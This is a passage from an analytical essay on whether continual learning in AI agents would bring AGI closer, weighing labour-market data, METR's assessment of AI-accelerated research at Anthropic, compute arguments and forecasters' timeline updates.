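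Any effect seems to be mostly on hiring. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the 2005–2019 growth trend would have produced. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the missing jobs to firms hiring fewer people, rather than dismissing workers.

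AI may not be the main cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing makes AI a less likely explanation too, because the fall began in the spring of 2023, when AutoGPT kept getting stuck in loops and no agent could do office work reliably. AI might have contributed later to a decline that started for other reasons. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would be 4.5 per cent of the expected jobs, far below Patel's quarter.

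Comparing firms avoids some of these problems, since interest rates rose for all of them. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, combined 34.8 million job advertisements from listed US companies with weekly data on how much work users gave to AI agents. Tsyvinski measured a company's exposure to agents by how much its share price tended to move with total agent use. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11 per cent lower growth in job advertisements over the following six months and 3.20 per cent lower growth over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which made agents considerably more capable, the six-month difference was 4.73 per cent. Exposure to AI use in general made no significant difference once Tsyvinski allowed for exposure to agents.

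This is the best sign so far that autonomy in particular reduces demand for workers, and it appeared while agents still learned mainly through notes. But share prices measure exposure only indirectly. The companies whose shares move with news about agents may be the same ones that investors expected to grow more slowly for some other reason. A company that advertises fewer jobs also may not be using agents to do that work.

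Young people seem to have lost the most. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August, which estimated that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

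In an international survey described by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, 78 per cent of firms used AI, and their executives put its net effect on employment over the past three years at close to zero. A net figure can hide losses in one department and gains in another, and more than 40 per cent of the firms expected some change in either direction. The executives also estimated that AI had added only 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. If agents had been replacing people on a large scale, output per remaining worker should have risen by more than that.

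### Slow adoption and the wait for a recession

Firms may not yet be using what agents can do. Only 25.0 per cent of US workplaces use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites. Amodei thinks adoption is slow even for products that are easy to install. A large company has to satisfy its lawyers and security staff, and its leaders have to persuade the managers below them, so it adopts a coding agent many months after a start-up does.

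Patel told him that people use slow adoption as an excuse for things models can't do. An agent should be much easier to take on than a person, because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes, and an employer can hire copies of one that has already proved itself. Yet firms hire people all the time, despite the trouble. This is a good argument against the idea that slow adoption explains everything. But the comparison is with hiring people, which firms have practised for centuries and have whole departments to handle. Slow adoption and the limits of the models can also operate together, since a firm has more reason to put off reorganising if the agent would still fail at half of the job.

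Firms might also wait for a downturn before acting on what they have learned. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed layoffs due to automation until recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects the present market, in which firms neither hire nor fire much, to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Sceptics quoted in the latter article add that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with their output. On this view, low unemployment in a growing economy is poor evidence about how many jobs AI could already do.

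### Which work went first

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman sees the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. In August the bank still described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October it saw them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

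The early losses match what agents could do first. The few freelance projects that agents completed well in 2025 included advertisements, logos, sound editing, written reports and code for interactive charts. Such work usually comes with a brief, and the client can quickly tell whether the result is good enough. Many firms already bought it from outsiders who knew little about them. Customer service, by contrast, depends on the firm's own rules, but firms with high staff turnover have had to write those rules down for new staff.

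The losses among beginners could support Patel, since beginners lack the knowledge of the firm that he thinks protects experienced staff. But beginners also do simpler work, which would make them easier to replace even if knowledge of the firm didn't matter. Tsyvinski's results give some reason to prefer the second explanation. The fall in job advertisements was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones. Outside recruits start without knowing the firm, whether they are senior or not, so general skill and judgement probably protected the senior jobs. Senior recruits might still learn the firm's ways faster, so Patel could be partly right.

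The combination of weak hiring and few layoffs fits Patel's view better. Firms are keeping staff who know the business and hiring few new ones, as they would if workplace knowledge were hard to replace. But they would also do this to avoid severance costs and bad feeling, and they did it in earlier slow periods when AI was not involved. A better test would compare workers by their time at the firm. If workplace knowledge protects workers, an invoice clerk with ten years at one company should be less likely to lose their job than an equally skilled clerk who joined last month, even where dismissing either would cost the same.

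For now, missing workplace knowledge explains only part of why agents have not replaced more people. An agent that fails more than half of freelance projects that come with a complete brief would not be ready for most jobs, even if it knew the firm perfectly. The Remote Labor Index leaves out the jobs that depend most on knowing colleagues and clients, so its rising scores give little idea of how close agents are to doing those jobs. Patel's explanation will be easier to judge if agents become able to complete nine in ten of the self-contained projects. If firms with enough time to adopt those agents still kept people for similar work inside the company, the most likely reason would be that the work requires something a brief doesn't contain.

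## How a learning agent could bring AGI closer

An AI bookkeeper that learned things its instructions leave out would be worth more to its employer, but that alone would not bring AGI closer. Its learning or its earnings would also have to improve AI in general. This could happen if copies in many jobs combined their experience in one model, if agents sped up AI research, or if the income from replacing workers paid for more computing power.

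### Pooled experience

Suppose a developer places copies of an agent in thousands of occupations. Each copy learns its job, and the developer combines the lessons in one model, so every later copy starts with all of them. Copies of a model might be able to merge their memories this way, which human workers can't do. Patel calls the outcome a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He thinks a system that is in effect learning every job in the world at once might soon amount to a superintelligence, even if its algorithms never improved again.

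Patel's December 2025 essay describes a more detailed version of this idea, from Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would learn on the job and send their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which the developer would train on all these lessons in batches. Each agent would have the general reasoning ability that Andrej Karpathy calls the "cognitive core", plus whatever its job requires.

Merging is the weakest of these steps. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an instruction that helped with one kind of bug did harm when the agent applied it to the others. A model trained on lessons from a million workplaces would have to work out where each lesson applies, and many would contradict one another. If one firm charges train tickets to the client and another pays for them itself, a merged model learns only that practice varies, so it still has to ask each firm. Rules from Claude Sonnet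 5 worked well for Mistral Large, but both models were handling the same 97 tasks at the same simulated bank.

Merging would probably preserve knowledge that applies across firms and lose much of what is specific to each one. That loss would be a serious problem for an AI employee but a smaller one for reaching AGI, because the milestones concern general ability. The test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI even allows three months to prepare for a job.

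The pool would also grow more slowly in value than in size. Patel expects each of the first thousand agents working as consultants to learn a great deal, and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed, and suspects that the gains follow a power law. With invented numbers, suppose the error rate after pooling the experience of N copies is

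E(N) = E(1) × N^(−0.1)

A thousand copies would then halve the errors of a single one, but halving them again would take a million.

Large pools of agents are still useful for learning about rare events. If a certain type of fraud turns up once in 100,000 assignments, a thousand agents with one assignment each have about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it, while a million agents are almost certain to. For AGI, though, the variety of occupations should matter more than the number of agents. A thousand agents in each of a thousand occupations would learn far more than a million agents all working as consultants.

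Variety may be hard to get, because firms hire agents only for work the agents can already do fairly well. The pool would fill first with lessons from programming and customer service. Some clients would also refuse to share. Law firms and hospitals have legal duties of confidentiality, and a company that has found a better way to price its bids won't want to teach it to competitors. Developers could offer a discount to customers who allow sharing, but customers would probably share their most valuable lessons last.

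### Greenblatt's compute argument

How far a learning agent could surpass people depends on how much computation its learning takes. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected developers to be running training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. Dividing one by the other gives

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

A single training run would therefore use as much computation as human brains do in 3,300 lifetimes. If a developer found an algorithm that learned as much from each example as the best human learners and used no more computation than a brain, the developer could use its existing chips to give one system thousands of lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt thinks this would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman AI. For that not to happen, AI must either keep learning less from each example than people do or match them only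 by using much more computation per example.

The conclusion depends on how much computation learning takes. If an AI needed a thousand times as much computation as the brain to learn as well as a human, the same training run would cover only about three lifetimes of learning. That might produce an excellent expert, but not clearly a superintelligence. Estimates of the brain's own computation also differ by several orders of magnitude, so the figure of 3,300 lifetimes could be far too high or too low.

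A learning agent also needs material to learn from. There is enough text for many lifetimes of reading, but feedback from work comes only as fast as the work is done. For example, a firm closes its annual accounts only once a year, so an agent working there could practise that task only once a year. A developer could instead have 3,300 copies work for one year each, but it would then have to merge what they learned. So for skills that come mostly from practice, the compute argument depends on merging lessons across copies, which is also the doubtful step in the argument from pooled experience.

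### Agents that speed up AI research

Agents could also bring AGI closer by doing the work that produces better agents, including the search for better ways to learn. Each improved generation would then take over more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point yet. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

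In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The estimate comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of agents and the division of computing power.

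IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26 per cent figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but none of it was fully autonomous.

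Claude rated its own contribution, which is a drawback, though the rise from under 1 per cent is probably too large to be explained by rating error alone. A bigger problem is that the share of tasks is a poor measure of speed. If the 26 per cent of tasks took up 26 per cent of researchers' time, and Claude saved all of that time and none elsewhere, output per person would rise by at most 35 per cent (1 / 0.74). Claude's help with the other tasks might well matter more.

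### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the project, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

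METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

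When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent doubling is a measurement error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is much less clear in publicly available models, and that the case for it depends on scores from models Anthropic has kept internal.

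In another respect the comparison is demanding, because METR was measuring a doubling of a pace that had already nearly doubled. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time METR's baseline starts.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which was the main reason they brought their forecasts forward. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life" in this area.

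Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

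The finding is still some evidence, because METR had often been cautious about such claims and had seen information it could not publish. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

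### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

Cotra asks readers to picture a tenfold speed-up as a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. The researcher in the bubble would soon run out of chips. An idea for a better training method has to be tested, and the test takes as long inside the bubble as the hardware requires. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt for this:

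software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If research labour, human or AI, rises tenfold while the computing power available for experiments stays the same, software progress speeds up about 3.5-fold. Overall progress speeds up by less, because some of it comes from larger training runs, which don't grow faster when research labour increases.

In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considered what an eightfold increase in code per researcher at Anthropic would imply. In one version, he assumed that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI. The table uses Greenblatt's formula to continue his calculation, showing the speed-up at each step. It assumes, for illustration, that half of earlier progress came from better algorithms and half from more training compute.

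| What speeds up | Factor | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | 8 | starting figure |
| A researcher's whole output | 2.8 | 8^0.5 |
| Progress in algorithms | 1.8 | 2.8^0.55 |
| Overall progress | 1.4 | (1.8 + 1) / 2 |

In this calculation, an eightfold increase in code speeds up AI progress by 40 per cent. Kwa's step assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. It also leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of the job, and including that help would raise the result.

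Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up in labour it would require. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress in algorithms has to become roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and computing power matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, so between 4 and 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to perhaps 10 today. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

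The agreement is not very strong evidence, because staff have overestimated such effects before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic's earlier survey mostly captured "vibes" and didn't correspond to any clear measure of productivity.

Tadepalli disputes METR's 80 per cent on related grounds. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company whose researchers work faster also has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This is partly a dispute about what to count, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra chips if AI had not enabled its researchers to use them. The distinction matters a good deal for forecasting, because a speed-up that needs extra chips will slow down when chips run short.

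*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a more pessimistic model, in which progress in algorithms depends on experimental compute alone, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would add nothing. This assumption is partly for mathematical simplicity, and it seems too extreme, since better researchers can run smaller experiments and stop hopeless ones early. But the link it removes, from more research labour to more progress, is the weakest in this route to AGI.

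Learning on the job would help most in choosing experiments, because an agent that understood why the last 500 had failed could choose the next one better. If learning doubled the value of each experiment, the effect in Greenblatt's formula would be the same as doubling compute (C), and software progress would be 37 per cent faster (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37) with no new chips. Detailed logs may already give research agents some of this benefit. The rest would come from what Lifland and colleagues call research taste, which people seem to acquire mainly by doing research.

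### Money for computing power

Agents that replaced workers would bring in revenue to pay for more chips, which would allow larger training runs and more experiments. AI revenue is already growing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, was growing eightfold a year in 2026, up from 4.7-fold in 2025.

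The weakest step is turning money into working computers. A chip factory takes several years to build, a large data centre usually takes more than one, and a connection to the power grid can take longer than the building. A developer that suddenly had much more money would at first have to bid for existing chips, so part of the money would only raise prices or take computing power from a rival. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic paid high prices for short-term contracts to get computing power quickly.

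The benefit depends on how fast computing power is already growing. Patel notes that the compute used to train leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year. At fourfold growth, compute doubles every six months, so a developer that suddenly doubled its budget and could spend it at once would be only six months ahead of schedule. A tenfold increase would put it about 20 months ahead.

Patel doesn't think this growth can continue past 2030, because of limits on chips, power and the share of the economy that anyone could spend on training. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same doubling of the budget would equal about 20 months of growth instead of six. Profit from replacing labour might therefore matter more in the 2030s than it does now. A company earning trillions of dollars could also finance power stations and chip factories that nobody would build on today's revenue, which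 would ease the limits on power and chips.

Before then, serving customers might even slow research, because every agent doing a firm's bookkeeping occupies chips that could be running experiments. A developer with a very successful agent and a fixed supply of chips has to choose between serving its customers and building its next model.

### Which comes first

The effect of continual learning on AGI also depends on whether it arrives before automated research or because of it. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers will produce continual learning, because they would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, while lacking the basic ability to learn that children have.

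Greenblatt still expects that order. His compute argument supports it, because an AI that learned as well and as cheaply as a person would leave very little time for anything to come afterwards. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI can take over coding, research will speed up so much that a method of flexible learning that now feels like something for 2032 could arrive later in the year AI reaches that point.

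Patel's comparison with children is weaker than it sounds. Models don't learn as a child does, yet they already carry out research tasks that take a skilled person days, so some research evidently doesn't require that kind of learning. METR's findings also suggest this, since research at Anthropic accelerated while agents still learned mainly from notes.

Models can speed up research without automating all of it, and the parts they can't yet do alone may be the ones that need years of accumulated judgement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that attempts to have AI train and improve new AI systems had so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. A new method of learning might require such a leap. However, agents could test thousands of modest variations on existing methods and score each one with a measure such as the gain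 in Continual Learning Bench. Using small models would keep costs down, though a method that stops a small network from forgetting may do little for a large one, which forgets less to begin with.

The order may also be less distinct than the debate suggests. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, continual learning develops gradually out of ordinary retraining. The weekly, then daily, fine-tuning that Kokotajlo described under Patel's essay comes from this scenario, where it serves as a makeshift system in early 2027 until more elegant and effective methods replace it around the middle of the year.

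If a new model comes out every four months, a lesson takes two months on average to reach it. With weekly retraining this would take three and a half days, and with daily retraining twelve hours. Every copy would receive the lesson, so frequent retraining would also be a crude way of pooling experience, with the same weakness in the merging.

The makeshift version requires no new ideas, but it does require a lot of work. Someone has to select the new data, run the training, check for lost abilities and repeat the safety tests, every week at first and later every day. Agents that could already do most of an AI company's engineering would make this practical. Partial automation of research would then lead to a poor form of continual learning. This would make the agents somewhat better researchers, and they might then find a better form.

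## How far a breakthrough would move forecasts of AGI

When news comes that someone has solved continual learning, forecasters will already have a view on how likely that was, and the size of the update should depend on that view. Take a forecaster who gives AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving before 2031 if a company solves continual learning by the end of 2028, and a 20 per cent chance if none does. (These numbers are invented.) If she gives a solution by that date a probability p, her overall forecast is

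P(AGI before 2031) = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p)

| Chance she gives to a solution | Forecast beforehand | Change if it comes | Change if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | +36 points | −4 points |
| 50% | 40% | +20 points | −20 points |
| 90% | 56% | +4 points | −36 points |

If a forecaster gives the breakthrough even odds, success raises her estimate by 20 points and failure lowers it by 20. If she was already 90 per cent sure of success, it raises her estimate by only 4 points, while failure lowers it by 36. In every row the average change, weighted by the probabilities, is zero. A forecaster who expects future news to raise her estimate should raise it now. So a forecaster who is almost certain that continual learning is about to arrive cannot consistently expect its arrival to shorten her timeline much.

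Real news would also be less clear than this. Patel expects companies to sell something called continual learning long before it works as well as human learning. Suppose the probability that a company announces such a product is 90 per cent if it has a real solution and 60 per cent if it doesn't. If the chance of a real solution was 50 per cent beforehand, the announcement raises it to only 60 per cent, and the forecast for AGI rises from 40 to 44 per cent. If the solution is real, most of the remaining 16-point rise would come only after customers had used the product for some months.

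Continual learning also explains only part of the gap between 60 and 20 per cent. If somebody solves it by 2028, AI research is probably going well in general, so the news would be evidence for earlier AGI even if the method itself contributed nothing. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland describes a similar link between two stages of his forecast. If AI takes over coding soon, that suggests each unit of computing and research produces a lot of progress, so the later steps to superintelligence should be quick too.

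### What divided forecasters in 2023

In November 2023, Cotra's median forecast for the arrival of AI able to do 99 per cent of remote jobs was 13 years, Kokotajlo's was 4 and Erdil's was 40. They disagreed about how much learning ability AI would need, and part of their dispute in *AI Timelines* was about in-context learning.

Cotra thought models were bad at learning new skills from a few examples. Enthusiasts were impressed that GPT-3 could translate into French after seeing a few examples, but it already knew both languages and learned from the examples only that the task was translation. GPT-4 was better and could pick up some unfamiliar games, but Cotra still rated it well below people. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah but can also run companies, and she saw nothing like that range in language models.

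She didn't think AI needed it to transform the world. Training had given models a huge stock of knowledge, and they could write lessons into an external memory. She compared the AI engineers she expected to grizzly bears, which are born with instincts for catching salmon. Such a system could be superb at AI research because developers had trained it for that, but slow to learn anything else. She still expected slow learning to cause many small problems that would take bigger models or tedious engineering to fix, which was one reason her date was later than Kokotajlo's.

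Kokotajlo found the abstract argument plausible but gave it less weight when he thought about actual AI research. GPT-4 could already code quite well. He worked at OpenAI at the time and guessed that an AI engineer that thought ten times as fast as a person would speed up the company's progress on algorithms about tenfold, even if people still chose the research directions.

Erdil gave only a 50 per cent chance that models based mainly on computing power captured most of what mattered. If they did not, he saw no clear route to AGI. He expected the systems of the early 2030s to be valuable but to have strange gaps, such as losing track of a long argument or failing to debug complicated code. He gave a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

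One proposed test would have measured something close to continual learning. Developers would train an AI to pick up new video games using only platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, then give it its first shooter. If it played decently after about an hour of experimenting, Erdil would have moved his forecast closer to Cotra's, and Cotra would have moved hers closer to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo said his forecast didn't depend on this kind of transfer.

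The three also said how much each stage of a hypothetical scenario would change their probability of AGI by 2027. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario quickly as a thought experiment.

| What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A larger model that can use a screen | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Training turns it into a general assistant agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
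| A still larger model plays some games well at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Continual training on customers' data steadily adds skills | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does essentially all the AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The fifth row is the closest the debate comes to a direct estimate of how much continual learning would move forecasts. It added 20 percentage points to Kokotajlo's forecast, 25 to Cotra's and 15 to Erdil's. This multiplied Kokotajlo's odds by 3.9 (from 70:30 to 90:10), Cotra's by 3 and Erdil's by 2.4, so they agreed about the strength of the evidence more than the percentages suggest. But some of each increase must be due to other developments at the same stage: researchers at AI companies had become about twice as productive, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

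Erdil's odds rose most in the last row, about 44-fold. He took that stage to mean that AI was doing nearly all the work of running an AI company, which he thought would already require AGI. He said his odds might hardly change if the AI could automate the research but not the company's other work. Kokotajlo has since judged that the real world had roughly reached the continual-training stage, a few months behind the scenario. Presumably he was counting frequent retraining by the developer.

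When Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo revisited their dialogue around the start of 2025, Erdil had shortened his timeline from 40 years to 30 because AI companies' revenue and progress in reasoning had impressed him. He thought agency and coherence over long contexts had improved only about as fast as he had expected. Cotra had shortened her timeline because agents could do programming tasks of several hours about twice as soon as she had predicted. Kokotajlo still predicted 2027. None of them mentioned an AI learning an unfamiliar kind of game, although two of the three had said that this would change their forecasts most.

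### Patel, Kokotajlo and the order of events

By June 2025 the disagreement between Patel and Kokotajlo had narrowed to a few years. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thought this was their only serious difference. He expected an AI that could take over coding by about early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's 2028 date for an agent that could do a small firm's taxes.

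The four-year gap exists because Patel expects continual learning before automated research and Kokotajlo expects the reverse. They should therefore react very differently to news that continual learning has been solved. To illustrate with numbers of my own, someone with Patel's view might give AGI by a certain date a 70 per cent chance if people solve continual learning first and 10 per cent if they don't, while someone with Kokotajlo's view might give 90 and 75 per cent. If both gave a solution a 50 per cent chance, the news would raise the first forecast by 30 percentage points and the second by 7.5. Several years of automated coding without a good learning method would be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's order of events.

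The date of a breakthrough also matters more on Patel's view. He expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, because training compute can't keep growing at its present rate. A learning method found in 2028 would arrive while compute was still growing fast. By 2034 that growth might have slowed, though a method found then could bring in the money to speed it up again.

Greenblatt's reply shows that people can give the same date for different reasons. Like Patel, he put his median for the point at which "things go crazy" at about 2032, but he thought something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding AI back on most useful tasks. News about continual learning should therefore have moved his forecast less than Patel's.

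### Nesov's case for no effect before 2029

Vladimir Nesov argued, after seeing the leading models of late 2025, that continual learning might make AI far more useful without bringing AGI closer in 2026–2028. His argument depends on a difference between two kinds of training:

1. Pre-training gives a model broad but shallow ability, because it covers almost everything people have written.
2. Reinforcement learning can give it deep, creative ability, as AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad showed. But developers still choose the skills and build the practice tasks for each one.
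3. The first products sold as continual learning may adapt a model to a particular job only at the shallow level of pre-training. An agent would know the firm's suppliers without getting any better at solving hard problems.
4. Nesov doubts that shallow ability will be enough for AGI at the computing power available before about 2029. AGI in that period would need reinforcement learning that worked across skills in general, and shallow adaptation doesn't supply it.

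He makes an exception for an agent that can set up its own reinforcement learning whenever it needs a new skill. That would be a general version of deep training, and he doesn't claim it would leave timelines unchanged. He also expects the shallow version to displace workers, attract public attention, and help secure funding for training systems that draw more than five gigawatts by 2028–2030. The profit from replacing labour could therefore still bring AGI closer, but only in the following decade.

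One reader objected that continual learning should lengthen the tasks agents can complete and therefore matter for AGI. That seems likely for jobs in which an agent keeps losing track of what it has done. Continual learning would help less with the tasks that GPT-5 failed in all six of METR's runs, because GPT-5 seemed not to know how to approach them.

Nesov's argument also assumes that AGI would not arrive by 2028 anyway. Many forecasters now think it might. They can agree with him that continual learning would make little difference before 2029, but their reason would be that automated research may produce AGI without it.

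### The August 2026 uplift model

The AI Futures Project published a simple model in August that can turn a faster rate of progress into a date. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds no speed, so the model assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed, doubles at regular intervals.

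Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the calculation gives May 2028, the same date that Lifland and colleagues found. The other rows below repeat the calculation with different inputs.

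| Change to the inputs | Time needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 2.5 months | 11 months | July 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

If continual learning halved the doubling time immediately, the Automated Coder would arrive between ten and eleven months earlier. If the breakthrough came a year later, in August 2027, only about nine months of the original wait would remain, and halving the doubling time would save less than five months. A method that gave engineers a single boost, one that doubled the value of uplift minus one without changing its growth rate, would save one doubling time, or five months.

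Halving the doubling time is a generous assumption for one invention, since reasoning models, much more reinforcement learning and better agents all coincided with the near-doubling of the pace on Epoch AI's index since April 2024. Even with that assumption, the forecast moves by only months. Continual learning can't bring AGI forward by more than the time left in a forecast, so it could move a median of 2045 much further.

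The inputs are uncertain. One survey of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25, and another seven months later put it at 4, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean, so they aren't directly comparable. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the estimate to about three and a half months because the model behind the second survey was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement that progress felt slower.

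The full model also allows for changes in computing power, in the number of researchers and in how much AI speeds up its own development. The group ran it in three versions, based on uplift, time horizons and the leading company's revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, but it is a weak reason because the same people chose the inputs to all three. They tried to choose the inputs before seeing any results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift estimates.

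The revenue version could mislead if agents began to learn on the job. It assumes that revenue rises with AI's general capability, and extends that relationship to the level expected when the Automated Coder arrives. An agent that learned how each accounts department works might bring in far more money without being any better at writing code. The extra revenue would make the forecast earlier even before any of it had been spent on new chips.

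### What moved the forecasts in 2026

From the start, the group based its early dates on long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress over many steps. Lifland told AXRP that when they began work on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at most other things. Kokotajlo expected that training with perhaps a few more orders of magnitude of computing devoted to agency might be enough. For him, agency was in large part noticing and correcting mistakes, but it also included breaking up a problem and knowing when to change approach, none of which requires continual learning.

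The group's median dates for the Automated Coder then changed as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none published |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none published |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes most of the April change to faster progress in agentic coding. New models had kept to the recent, faster trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the forecast forward by a little over six months.

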